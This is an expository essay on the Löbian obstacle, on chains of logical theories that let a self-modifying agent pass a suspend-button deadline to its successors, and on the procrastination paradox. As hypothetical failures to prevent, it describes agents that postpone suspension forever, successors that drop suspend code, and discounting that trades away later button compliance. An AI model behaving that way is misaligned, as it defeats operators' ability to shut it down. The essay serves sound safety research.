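Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory, but the limit of seven is not their main reason. One rule generates all the theories, so a stack of 10^100 is as easy to describe as a stack of seven. An agent that rewrote itself a million times a second would take more than 10^86 years to use up the larger stack. For a suspend button, the countdown is therefore more a theoretical problem than a practical one.

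The loss of strength is harder to dismiss. T7 proves that T6 is consistent, which T6 cannot do, so each generation can prove less than the one that built it. This is odd for a process meant to produce better and better planners. Starting with a theory above all the finite levels doesn't avoid the problem, because the first successor must use one of the finite levels, and each later successor must use a lower one. To avoid this descent, the agent would need an infinite sequence of theories in which each one supports trust in the next.

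### The Gödel machine

The obstacle also affects an earlier and more ambitious design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof of the target theorem, which states that switching to the replacement now has higher utility than continuing with the present program. The machine switches once it has the proof.

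Continuing with the present program includes the chance of finding a better replacement later, so a proof of the target theorem shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find. Schmidhuber states this as a theorem about global optimality, "assuming consistency of the underlying formal system". The proof also covers all later rewrites affected by the current one.

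This wide coverage makes the proof hard to find. If the replacement is another Gödel machine with the same theory, its utility depends on the rewrites it will approve by proof, and the present machine cannot prove that their shared theory is consistent. People studying the machine from outside may assume consistency, as Schmidhuber's theorem does, but the machine would have to prove it.

Fallenstein and Soares also conclude that a Gödel machine cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than staying as it is. They treat the machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. To prove that a rewrite is better, it has to prove a limit on how well it might do by staying as it is. But it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case its verifier could accept any policy and the suggester might, by luck, offer the best one.

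That conclusion seems too strong for one of Schmidhuber's examples. There, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. If the machine switches to a program that only presses the lever, it starts collecting the maximum at once, and every step of delay loses reward that no later program can recover. The proof can be short because the replacement is a fixed program that doesn't rely on proofs. Schmidhuber also suggests that the machine might easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. The obstacle returns in this case, because finding proofs faster helps only if acting on those proofs helps.

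### Does the obstacle matter?

Some critics think the problem is artificial because the agent only needs to require a proof of safety with every modification. The agent chooses its own modifications, so it can keep to those that are easy to reason about. For example, it could sort the possible states of the water plant into a finite number of groups, list every move between groups that the new code might cause, and check that no sequence of moves leads from a button press to a missed deadline. Techniques like this have worked well on fairly complex software. The agent would reject some safe modifications because it couldn't prove them safe, but the critics consider this a small loss.

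Fallenstein replied that the problem starts with requiring a proof for every modification. People who propose this rule believe that the agent will stay safe because it changes itself only when it has a proof. They are inferring safety from the existence of a proof, as line 4 does. The agent has to make the same inference before it can approve a successor that will follow the same rule. Its builders cannot avoid the inference by studying the code more closely, because they cannot examine the millionth version, which its predecessor will have designed on principles they do not know. Both the builders and the first agent can trust that version only because of how it came about.

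The critics' method works well for a successor whose behaviour the agent can map out in advance, and a suspend deadline is a good property to check this way. But the method does not cover how to approve a successor that will later judge designs nobody has thought of yet. So whether the obstacle matters in practice depends on whether anyone will build long chains of such agents and leave them to approve their own successors.

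In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein considered an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. A failure risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite would give it a 99 percent chance of getting through a billion rewrites without a failure. Fallenstein knew of no way other than formal proof to be that confident about untested situations.

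Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, preferred a statistical tool called a martingale, which can limit the total risk over a very long time even if every step carries some risk. Fallenstein agreed that this would permit slightly larger risks at some steps but thought most rewrites would still need extreme confidence. Experiments could not provide that confidence, because nobody can test how an AI will behave after it has become far more capable than its testers.

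Steinhardt and Dario Amodei argued the point with Yudkowsky in an October 2013 conversation, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees only under the conditions of the original trials, and he expected conditions to change drastically as an AI became more capable. He thought most of the AI could reason by probability, but the core that handles self-modification should work like a theorem prover. Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would break down long before it became powerful.

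Yudkowsky replied that this holds for beliefs but not for goals. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which the AI can notice and correct, but nothing in the world contradicts an altered goal. For example, a new version without suspend code would run the pumps as well as before, so the fault would not show until somebody pressed the button. Regular drills would catch a simple omission, but not a descendant that the operators don't know about.

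Today's self-improving systems don't attempt such proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that they check their changes with statistical estimates or benchmark scores. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them, but they have no guarantee that a property will survive repeated rewriting. Moser and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong, in which a program has ten tasks and a gate accepts any rewrite that completes more of them within a time limit. Over five rewrites, the number completed in time rises from zero to five, while the number the program can complete at all falls from ten to five. The gate accepts every rewrite because the losses occur only after the time limit, and the gate doesn't measure performance beyond that limit.

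## A chain of theories that can hand on a suspend deadline

The water-plant agent runs out of approvals when it uses a finite stack of theories, because each generation moves down one level and the stack has a lowest level. An infinite chain has no lowest level, so an agent could keep moving along it as long as each theory supports enough trust in the next. The trust required depends on the property the agent wants to pass on, and a suspend deadline requires very little.

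### Consistency and trust in Π1 theorems

To approve a new version that uses a theory T′, the old version needs line 4 of the six-line argument, that for every action a, if T′ proves the deadline promise C(a), then C(a) is true. If T′ includes PA, Con(T′) is enough, because a finite computation would refute any false C(a), so T′ would be inconsistent if it proved one. The old version must establish this for all actions and all records of presses at once. It can, because PA proves, as a single general theorem, that the outcome of every finite computation is provable in PA. The same argument works for any Π1 statement in place of C(a).

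The converse also holds. The statement 0 = 1 is Π1, so anyone who trusts all the Π1 theorems of T′ must believe that T′ does not prove it. Trusting a theory's Π1 theorems is therefore equivalent to believing that the theory is consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) lists this as the lowest case of a general equivalence, which a theory much weaker than PA can prove. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives a version for an even weaker theory, restricted to statements whose individual cases are quick to check.

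This reduces what approval requires from the whole reflection schema to one axiom, but the agent still can't meet that requirement for its own theory, since a consistent T cannot prove Con(T). Alternating between two theories also fails. Suppose T proves Con(T′) and T′ proves Con(T). Since Con(T) is a Π1 theorem of T′, T can infer Con(T), which is impossible for a consistent T by Gödel's theorem. Łełyk and Walsh explain that longer loops fail too. The agent needs a sequence of theories that never returns to an earlier one.

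### A chain with full trust and false theorems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes a chain with far more trust than a deadline requires. In this "waterfall", each theory proves the whole reflection schema for the next. The obvious recipe is

W_n = PA + all statements "if W_{n+1} proves φ, then φ".

Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof, mostly by Will Sawin, that such recipes are legitimate. The recipe looks circular because the axioms of each theory refer to the next theory and there is no last theory to start from, but the diagonal lemma can define all the theories at once, so at least one sequence fits the recipe. The sequence is unique in the sense that any two solutions are equivalent, meaning that their corresponding theories have the same theorems. To show this, suppose PA proves that two solutions are equivalent.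 Every theory in both solutions includes PA, so it proves this too. The axioms that refer to one solution are then interchangeable with the axioms that refer to the other, so the solutions are equivalent. PA can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the solutions are equivalent, then they are", and by Löb's theorem it proves that they are equivalent.

Unfortunately, the sequence in which every W_n is inconsistent also satisfies the definition. If W_{n+1} is inconsistent, it proves 0 = 1, so adding "if W_{n+1} proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" to PA makes W_n inconsistent too. Since only one sequence satisfies the definition, every theory in the simple waterfall is inconsistent.

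A chain in which each theory fully trusts the next needs a condition that removes that trust in a case that never actually arises. Łełyk and Walsh reconstruct such a chain, which the logician Albert Visser published in 1988. The nth theory contains the reflection schema for the next theory unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If there is such a number, the nth theory consists only of basic arithmetic. All these theories are consistent if ZF is, but each proves that ZF is inconsistent.

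The theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite chain are also consistent but unsound. No change to the condition would fix this, because the theories in an infinite chain with full trust can be true only in structures with nonstandard numbers.

Even so, these theories would be safe to use for a suspend deadline. They are consistent, so their Π1 theorems are true, and if an agent used them to prove C(a), then C(a) would be true. The agent could still wrongly conclude that suspension will eventually happen, as with the device that searches forever for a contradiction.

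### A sound chain

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein built a chain that asks for less trust and has no false theorems. Its definition is given by Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*:

T_n = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(T_{n+1})),

where ψ(n) says that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

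For any particular n, PA can settle ψ(n) by decoding n and checking whether it encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n encodes one. So T_n proves ψ(n), and Con(T_{n+1}) then follows from its extra axiom.

Without ψ(n), the recipe would be T_n = PA + Con(T_{n+1}). The sequence of inconsistent theories would also fit this recipe, so every theory in the chain would be inconsistent. The condition ψ(n) prevents this because PA can prove each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but cannot prove "for every n, ψ(n)", which amounts to Con(ZFC). PA therefore cannot prove that all the links hold, although each one does.

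The proof that T_0 is consistent starts inside ZFC with the supposition that ZFC is inconsistent:

1. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can prove this by checking.
2. The extra axiom of T_n begins with "if ψ(n)", so it adds nothing. T_n has the same theorems as PA.
3. ψ(n−1) is true, so T_{n−1} is equivalent to PA + Con(PA). In the same way, T_{n−2} is equivalent to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T_0.
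4. ZFC proves that all the theories in this finite stack are consistent, so T_0 is consistent.

ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent", and so also proves the contrapositive, "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". Now suppose, reasoning outside ZFC, that T_0 is inconsistent. Then there is a finite proof of a contradiction in T_0, and ZFC can verify it. ZFC therefore proves that T_0 is inconsistent, and hence that ZFC itself is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T_0 is too.

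If T_0 is consistent, so is every later theory in the chain. If T_1 were inconsistent, T_0 would prove this by verifying a derivation of a contradiction in T_1. But T_0 also proves Con(T_1), so T_0 would itself be inconsistent. The same argument applies to each later theory and its successor.

T_n is also sound. Its only axiom beyond those of PA is ψ(n) → Con(T_{n+1}), which is true because, as we have just seen, T_{n+1} is consistent. All of T_n's axioms are therefore true, and so is everything it proves.

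Logicians already knew that such chains exist. Łełyk and Walsh credit the result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who were answering a question from Haim Gaifman. The same theorem also shows that, for any chain of consistent theories that a program can list, PA cannot prove the general statement that every link holds, so the gap between proving each link and proving all of them is unavoidable. Fallenstein's contribution was to connect the result to agents that build successors.

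### Three generations at the water plant

Suppose the agent now running the plant, version 0, uses T_0. It is considering an action b₁ that installs version 1, which has better planning code and uses T_1. Version 1 may later take an action b₂ that installs version 2, which uses T_2, and version 2 may take an action b₃ that installs version 3. Each version's verifier accepts an action a only if it is given a proof of C(a) in that version's theory.

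| | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | T_0 | T_1 | T_2 |
| Proves by checking one number | ψ(0) | ψ(1) | ψ(2) |
| Infers from its extra axiom | Con(T_1) | Con(T_2) | Con(T_3) |
| Infers from consistency, for every a | If T_1 proves C(a), then C(a) | If T_2 proves C(a), then C(a) | If T_3 proves C(a), then C(a) |
| Learns from its successor's code | Version 1 takes its fallback action or one that T_1 proves to satisfy C | Version 2 takes its fallback action or one that T_2 proves to satisfy C | Version 3 takes its fallback action or one that T_3 proves to satisfy C |
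| Concludes | C(b₁) | C(b₂) | C(b₃) |

As in the six-line argument, each version also has to check its successor's fallback action and its response to any press that comes before it acts.

Version 0 approves b₁ without having seen any design for version 2. C(b₁) still covers version 2 and all later versions, because version 1 will install version 2 only with a proof of C(b₂), and version 0 has established that such proofs are reliable. This satisfies the Vingean principle. Version 0 also does not have to prove that version 1 will approve a successor, because if version 1 fails to find a proof, it takes its fallback action and the button still works.

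The arithmetic stays easy because the agent at generation n has to inspect only one number, which has just 101 digits even after 10^100 generations. The finite stack could also have 10^100 levels, but its designers had to choose a starting level in advance. In this chain, the index goes up with each rewrite and has no upper limit.

### What the chain assumes

C(a) must be Π1, so the agent has to model the plant as a computable world. The model can leave outside events such as sensor readings unspecified, as it does button presses, if C(a) quantifies over every finite record of them.

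The description of the action matters too. Fallenstein writes the agent's requirement as b → G, "if the agent takes action b, then the goal G holds". For b → G to be Π1 when G is, b should be a bounded formula, in which every "for all" and "there is" ranges only over numbers below a stated limit. "Load this program into the controller at step 50" can be written that way, but "Keep valve 3 shut at every future step" can't, because no finite check confirms it. If b were the second statement, refuting b → G would require confirming that the valve is kept shut forever. The agent can avoid this by using b to describe only the code being installed, and covering the code's endless behaviour in the proof.

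The last assumption is that ZFC is consistent. If it weren't, the agent would eventually reach a generation n whose number coded a proof of a contradiction. T_n would then be equivalent to PA, and version n could not approve a successor that used T_{n+1}, so it would take its fallback action. Until then, the agent would in effect have used a finite stack built from PA, which gives no reason to doubt its approvals. The agent needs the consistency of ZFC to guarantee that the approvals can continue forever. In practice, only a contradiction with a very short proof would stop the agent, because under the usual codings even a proof of a few hundred symbols has a code number with more than a hundred digits.

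Fallenstein remarks that the chain also works without ZFC if ψ(n) is instead the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T_0. If this T_0 were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories PA, PA + Con(PA) and so on, each reached in finitely many steps. Anyone who believes that all those theories are consistent can therefore accept the whole chain.

### Each successor proves a little less

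T_n proves every theorem of T_{n+1}, because the only axiom that T_{n+1} adds to PA is Π1, and T_n proves that the Π1 theorems of T_{n+1} are true. But T_n also proves Con(T_{n+1}), which T_{n+1} cannot prove. So every rewrite loses some theorems, as in the finite stack.

Fallenstein argues that this loss has a limit. Logicians compare theories by their proof-theoretic ordinals, which are infinite numbers that measure how far a theory can extend induction. Along the chain, these ordinals can stay the same or fall, but no sequence of ordinals can keep falling forever. They must therefore all be equal from some generation onward, and an agent could start there. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

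However, equal ordinals give only a rough assurance. PA and PA + Con(PA) also have the same ordinal, so comparing ordinals does not detect the loss of the consistency statements that the agent gives up at each step. Losing them probably has little effect on planning the pumps, but it limits which successors each version can approve.

An agent that uses T_0 can approve a successor that uses T_1, but not one that uses T_0. This makes T_1 useful even though T_0 proves everything that the later theories prove. If we rejected T_1 because a stronger theory exists, we would also have to reject T_0 and eventually every sound theory, since T_0 + Con(T_0) proves more than T_0 and the same step can be repeated.

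Version 0 cannot approve a successor that uses a stronger theory. T_0 cannot prove the consistency of any theory U that includes PA and proves Con(T_0). If it could, it could also prove its own consistency, because U proves Con(T_0). ZFC is one such theory, so version 0 could not approve a version 1 whose verifier accepted proofs in ZFC.

There are two ways to make this less restrictive. The agent's suggester can use any mathematics to find promising designs, as long as it produces a proof that the verifier accepts. The designers can also start from a theory stronger than PA, since Łełyk and Walsh note that the method works over other base theories, including every sound one that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. But in either case, the designers must decide at the outset which theory is the strongest the verifiers may use. If version 5 discovers a new axiom that would make many safe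 designs provable, its verifier can't adopt that axiom using this method.

### One theory with an unknown countdown

The 2013 tiling paper also describes parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, which we can think of as the number of steps that remain. The resulting theory, T_κ, has this further axiom for every formula φ(κ):

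if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1).

An agent that uses T_κ may therefore rely on a successor's proofs in the same theory, as long as it lowers the countdown by one. Löb's theorem does not apply directly, because under the axiom a proof of φ(κ) implies φ(κ−1), not φ(κ).

We can show by induction that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, because they are conditional on κ > 0. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then anything T_κ proves about κ is true of n. This is what the axioms state when κ is n+1, so they are true in that case too.

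To use T_κ at the water plant, we replace C(a) with C_κ(a), the statement that after action a, every press during the next κ steps suspends the agent and all its descendants k steps after the press. The agent accepts an action a only if T_κ proves C_κ(a). Suppose again that action b installs a new version of the agent, which will act one step later under the same rule.

If κ is 0, C_κ(b) covers no presses and holds trivially. If κ is greater than 0, the old version can check from the code that the new one handles a press during the first step. The new version then takes either its fallback action, which the old version has checked, or an action a for which T_κ proves C_κ(a). In the second case, the axiom gives C_{κ−1}(a), which covers the next κ−1 steps. With the first step, that makes κ steps, so the old version has proved C_κ(b). The new version can approve its own successor in the same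 way.

Since T_κ is sound for every value of κ, the people who run the plant can substitute 1, 2, 3 and so on for κ. This shows that action b keeps the promise for any finite number of steps, and therefore at every step. The full deadline property follows, even though the agent proved it only up to an unspecified horizon.

An agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ and can always tile, according to a comment under *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post on the forum LessWrong. By the soundness argument, T_κ is true whether κ is a million or a billion, so it can never prove that κ is smaller than any particular number. This means no generation can discover that the countdown has run out and stop approving successors.

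In this chain, unlike Fallenstein's, successors don't lose theorems, and the trust extends to every formula, not only Π1 ones. But the goal must divide into promises about finite horizons, as a deadline does. The proof also assumes that at least one time step passes for each rewrite. If the agent rewrote itself twice within a step, the countdown would drop by two while only one step passed, so κ would have to count rewrites as well as time. The chain still doesn't allow a successor that reasons in a stronger theory.

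Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implement one such method, a reflection principle, in HOL4, which is software that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They build a model of the logic inside itself and show that statements have the same meaning in the model as outside it. If the inner logic proves a statement, the statement is true in the model and therefore true outside it. This requires assuming that a large cardinal exists, and the inner copy cannot use that assumption again to trust a further copy. An extension called model polymorphism allows repeated use but requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. It is intended for a system that can replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always keeping some safety property. A suspend deadline would need much weaker assumptions, since consistency is enough for it.

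### A whole utility function in the same form

Fallenstein and Soares put a comparison of total expected utility, about as broad a goal as an agent can have, into Π1 form. This is a reason to doubt that the deadline's small scope is what makes it easy to pass on.

Let u_t be the expected utility that the agent receives at step t if it takes the proposed action, and v_t the expected utility if it takes its fallback action. All these values lie between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies them by discount factors γ_t, which count later steps for less and have a finite sum. It wants to prove that

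γ_0u_0 + γ_1u_1 + γ_2u_2 + … ≥ γ_0v_0 + γ_1v_1 + γ_2v_2 + …

As written, this compares two infinite sums, which no finite computation can complete. But it is equivalent to the following statement about finite sums. For every N and M,

γ_0u_0 + … + γ_Nu_N + R_N ≥ γ_0v_0 + … + γ_Mv_M,

where R_N is the sum of all the discount factors after step N. The left side gives the proposed action the highest possible score at every step after N, and the right side gives the fallback nothing after step M. If the proposed action is at least as good overall, it must pass all these lenient tests. Conversely, R_N shrinks towards 0 as N grows, so an action that passes every test is at least as good overall. If the discount factors, their total and the expected utilities are rational numbers that a program can compute, then each test is a finite calculation and the whole statement is Π1.

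For example, let the discount factors be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, with a total of 2, and let the proposed action yield 0.5 at every step and the fallback 0.75. The true totals are 1 and 1.5, so the comparison is false. With N = 1, the proposed action gets 0.75 from the first two steps and at most 0.5 from all later steps, so its total is at most 1.25. With M = 2, the fallback already has 1.3125 from its first three steps. These two sums refute the comparison, just as one missed deadline refutes S_k.

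An agent that uses T_n can therefore rely on such comparisons when its successor proves them in T_{n+1}. According to Fallenstein and Soares, this supports a result like their original argument for approving rewrites, though they do not give all the details. The chain works for a whole discounted utility function as well as for a suspend button.

Proving that the successor's theory is consistent is no longer enough if the agent requires the proposed action to be strictly better. The agent then has to prove that there are an N and an M at which the proposed action's score so far exceeds the fallback's, even if the fallback gets the highest possible score from then on. A finite calculation can confirm this but not refute it, and a consistent theory can prove false statements of this form, such as "PA is inconsistent". Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a strict improvement of this kind, so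 it has the same problem.

The promise to suspend eventually is even less demanding than S_k, but it is Π2, and consistency does not make proofs of it reliable. Whether this chain can pass on a property depends on whether every failure would show up in some finite observation, not on how broad the property is.

Because S_k is narrow, it is also easier to state and verify than the utility comparison. The designers have to define what counts as suspended and which machines count as descendants, but they don't need a program that computes the expected utility of every action at every future step. The old version can verify a short suspend routine by reading it. To verify the utility comparison, it would have to show that the new version's fallback action does at least as well as its own across everything the utility function measures.

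The two goals also weight later presses differently. S_k gives a press at step 100 the same weight as one tomorrow. With discount factors that halve at every step, a failure to suspend at step 100 can reduce utility at that step by at most 1/2^100. An agent that faithfully passed on this utility function would accept a successor certain to ignore the button at that step in exchange for a tiny gain today.

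## A promise to suspend eventually: the procrastination paradox

To pass on a promise to suspend eventually, an agent must trust that its successor's theory is more than just consistent. Too much trust causes a different failure, in which every version leaves the suspending to the next one.

### A button that stays unpressed

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this failure with a different button, which the agent itself is supposed to press. The agent wants the button pressed at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code. The agent reasons that it will then either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step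 and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Their formal version uses the suggester and verifier. The agent can make only one observation, so O = {ô}, and it has two actions, A = {1, 0}, where 1 is pressing the button and 0 is doing nothing. The fallback action is 1. If π(ô) is the action that the agent's own code selects, the expected utilities are

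EU(ô, 1) = 1,

EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, π(ô)).

To take action 0, the agent needs a proof that EU(ô, 0) is at least 1. Suppose that its theory T includes the reflection schema for T itself. The proof is then short:

1. At the next step, the agent will take either action 1 or an action a for which T proves EU(ô, a) ≥ 1.
2. If T proves EU(ô, a) ≥ 1, then EU(ô, a) ≥ 1.
3. In both cases, EU(ô, π(ô)) ≥ 1.
4. Therefore EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1.

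The verifier accepts this proof and the agent takes action 0. But then π(ô) is 0, so the second equation becomes EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which is true for any value of EU(ô, 0).

A theory with this much self-trust is inconsistent, so it would prove line 4 anyway. But the argument doesn't depend on the inconsistency, since it also works in a consistent infinite chain where each version fully trusts the next theory. A similar argument defeats a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

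If T is ZFC, the agent can't establish line 2, so it takes its fallback action, pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. The lack of self-trust that stops an agent from approving a harmless rewrite also stops it from putting off its task forever. A good solution to the obstacle must therefore not bring the paradox back.

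### Putting off suspension

The paradox transfers easily to the water plant, although Fallenstein and Soares do not apply it to suspension. Suppose the operators press the suspend button, and the agent has promised only to suspend eventually. Its fallback is to suspend at once. But the pumps are doing useful work, so the suggester searches for a proof that the agent can run for one more step and still keep its promise.

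If the agent fully trusts the next version's theory, it can find a proof that suspension will come eventually. The next version will either suspend or have a proof that suspension will come later, and the agent trusts that proof. Every version approves one more step for the same reason, so the plant never suspends. The operators can't point to a step at which the agent broke its promise.

Under S_k, the delay has to stop. Suppose k is 3 and someone presses the button at step 100. The deadline is then step 103, so the versions in charge at steps 100 and 101 may keep the pumps running. At step 102, a finite computation shows that another step of pumping would miss the deadline. A consistent theory cannot also prove that another step of pumping keeps the promise, so the version in charge suspends everything. A promise to suspend eventually has no deadline, so it stays the same even after a million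 steps of delay.

Some readers of the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that the paradox matters. One pointed out that the agent's argument is an induction without a base case. If the sequence of successors must end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a limit, then one of the agents presses the button. Another reader found infinite decision problems too unlikely to worry about.

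A finite future would not help the operators much. If the agent knows the plant will close in 30 years, it can keep its promise by suspending on the last day.

Discounting later presses gives the agent a reason to hurry. If pressing the button at the next step is worth only 0.9 times as much as pressing it now, the agent can no longer prove that waiting is just as good. But discounting also makes the agent care less about presses far in the future.

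### Nonstandard models

Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that the problem affects every infinite chain of theories in which each theory proves that the next is sound. All the theories in such a chain have only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains "numbers" larger than every ordinary one.

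We can show that such models exist by adding to PA a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these axioms is true of the ordinary numbers if c is large enough. A proof can use only finitely many axioms, so no proof leads to a contradiction. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the enlarged theory therefore has a model, in which c is larger than every ordinary number. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* gives a short version of this argument.

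Some theories have only nonstandard models. The blog discussion *Nonstandard Arithmetic* (2020) gives the example of PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. No ordinary number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, so any number that codes one in a model of this theory must be nonstandard. The device that suspends only when it finds such a proof does suspend in these models, but at a nonstandard step.

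The button story leads to a short proof of the theorem. Suppose a program can list a sequence of theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ..., each of which includes PA and proves the reflection schema for the next. Let E(n) be the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button", and let agent n press the button unless T_n proves E(n). The diagonal lemma allows this circular definition.

1. By the rule, T_n proves that if agent n+1 does not press the button, then T_{n+1} proves E(n+1).
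2. T_n also proves that if T_{n+1} proves E(n+1), then E(n+1) is true.
3. So T_n proves that agent n+1 or some later agent presses the button, which is E(n).
4. This holds for every n, so by the rule no agent ever presses the button.
5. E(n) is therefore false for every n, although T_n proves it.

Each theory proves something false about the ordinary numbers, so the standard model is not a model of it. In a nonstandard model of T_n, some agent presses the button, but that agent's number is nonstandard. At the water plant, the corresponding suspension would come after every ordinary-numbered step, so it would never happen.

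*Waterfall Truth Predicates* describes descending chains of trust as "a kind of illusion of self-trust" and finds a similar fault in a chain built from definitions of truth. It uses Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences in which each asserts that all the later ones are false. The theory proves that every sentence is false. But if they are all false, each is true, because all the later ones are false.

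### How much trust can descend forever

The suspend-eventually property doesn't require trust in everything a successor proves. Łełyk and Walsh classify intermediate degrees of trust by n-consistency. Π3 statements have the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c, a mechanically checkable condition holds", and Π4, Π5 and so on continue the alternation. Σ_n statements alternate in the same way but begin with "there is". A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π_n statement, or equivalently, if all its Σ_n theorems are true, or if all its Π_{n+1} theorems are true.

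The suspend-eventually property is Π2, so an agent that wants to pass it on has to trust that its successor's theory is 1-consistent. Suppose a theory proves that the plant will suspend after a press at step 100, but the plant actually runs forever. Then "the plant is running at every step after 100" is a true Π1 statement that contradicts the theory, so the theory isn't 1-consistent.

Łełyk and Walsh take the results for 1-consistency and 2-consistency from *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018). The table puts them next to the result for consistency and shows what is possible when a program can list the theories and the trust is justified.

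| What each theory proves about the next | Theorems it can rely on | Promise it can pass on | Infinite chain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1 | S_k | Yes |
| 1-consistency | Π2 | Suspend eventually | Yes |
| 2-consistency | Π3 | Any Π3 promise | No |

So the promise to suspend eventually falls just on the possible side.

Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no chain T_0, T_1, T_2, ... of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. Suppose there is one. Removing T_0 leaves another such chain. The statement that each remaining theory proves the next 2-consistent is a true Π2 statement, because it has the form "for every n there is a proof". Since T_0 is 2-consistent, it is consistent with this statement. T_0 also proves that T_1 is 2-consistent, so it is consistent to assume that such a chain exists. Basic arithmetic plus this assumption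 therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, and no such chain exists.

The proof fails for 1-consistency because a 1-consistent theory can contradict a true Π2 statement. The button proof fails at the same step. E(n) is the Σ2 statement that there is a later agent m such that no number codes a proof of E(m) in T_m. Trusting a theory's Σ2 theorems amounts to believing that the theory is 2-consistent.

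Montalbán and Shavrukov asked whether a chain with 2-consistency can exist if listing it requires solving the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh found that it can if the formula describing the chain picks out each theory's axioms directly, but not if the formula picks out the code number of a program that lists the axioms and each theory has to use that formula to identify the next theory and prove it 2-consistent. Neither case helps an agent that has to install a working verifier in its successor, since no ordinary program can compute the whole sequence of theories.

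### A chain for the open-ended promise

The theories in Pakhomov and Walsh's chain for 1-consistency extend elementary arithmetic, which is weaker than PA. The extra axiom of T_n asserts that some number p codes an IΣ2 proof of a false Σ1 statement, where IΣ2 is a fragment of PA, and that we can stack Π2 trust in elementary arithmetic p − n levels high.

T_n can prove that p is none of the numbers from 0 to n by checking each one. So p − n is at least 1, and T_n can remove the top level of trust to justify T_{n+1}, which needs p − (n+1) levels. IΣ2 proves no false Σ1 statements, so p must be nonstandard, and repeatedly subtracting 1 from a nonstandard number never reaches zero. The extra axiom is false of the standard numbers, but Pakhomov and Walsh prove that it has no false Π2 consequences, and an agent needs only Π2 theorems for this promise.

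Łełyk and Walsh give a more general construction that avoids even this false axiom. When the construction starts from PA, each T_n adds the statement that if certain Σ1 statements are true, then T_{n+1} is 1-consistent. These Σ1 statements are the ones with proofs numbered up to n in a particular theory that extends part of PA. They are all true, so the condition is always met, and the added statement is also true. The construction resembles Fallenstein's chain, with 1-consistency in place of consistency.

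Designers would have to adopt theories made for the purpose. Walsh (2021) reports in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* that every known infinite descent in consistency strength uses self-reference or other logical tricks, while the theories that mathematicians use in practice seem to have no such descent. Nobody has proved that they have none, partly because nobody has precisely defined a natural theory.

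### How the delay ends

After someone presses the suspend button, each version in a sound chain can still justify pumping for one more step, because it trusts the next version's proof that suspension will come. But the versions cannot all keep delaying. The chain's theorems about suspension are true, so if any version proves that suspension will come later, it will.

Suppose each version has a fixed time limit for finding a proof and suspends the plant if it finds none. In Łełyk and Walsh's construction, version n has to check every code up to n before it can rely on the next theory. Whenever a code is a proof of "there is a number with this property", the version has to establish that such a number exists by searching for one. The search always succeeds, but it can take extremely long. Since the versions cannot all delay, one of them must fail to finish its proof within the limit and therefore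 suspend the plant.

The rule in the button proof has no time limit. An agent following it acts only if no proof exists at all, and a machine could not confirm that by searching through proofs one by one.

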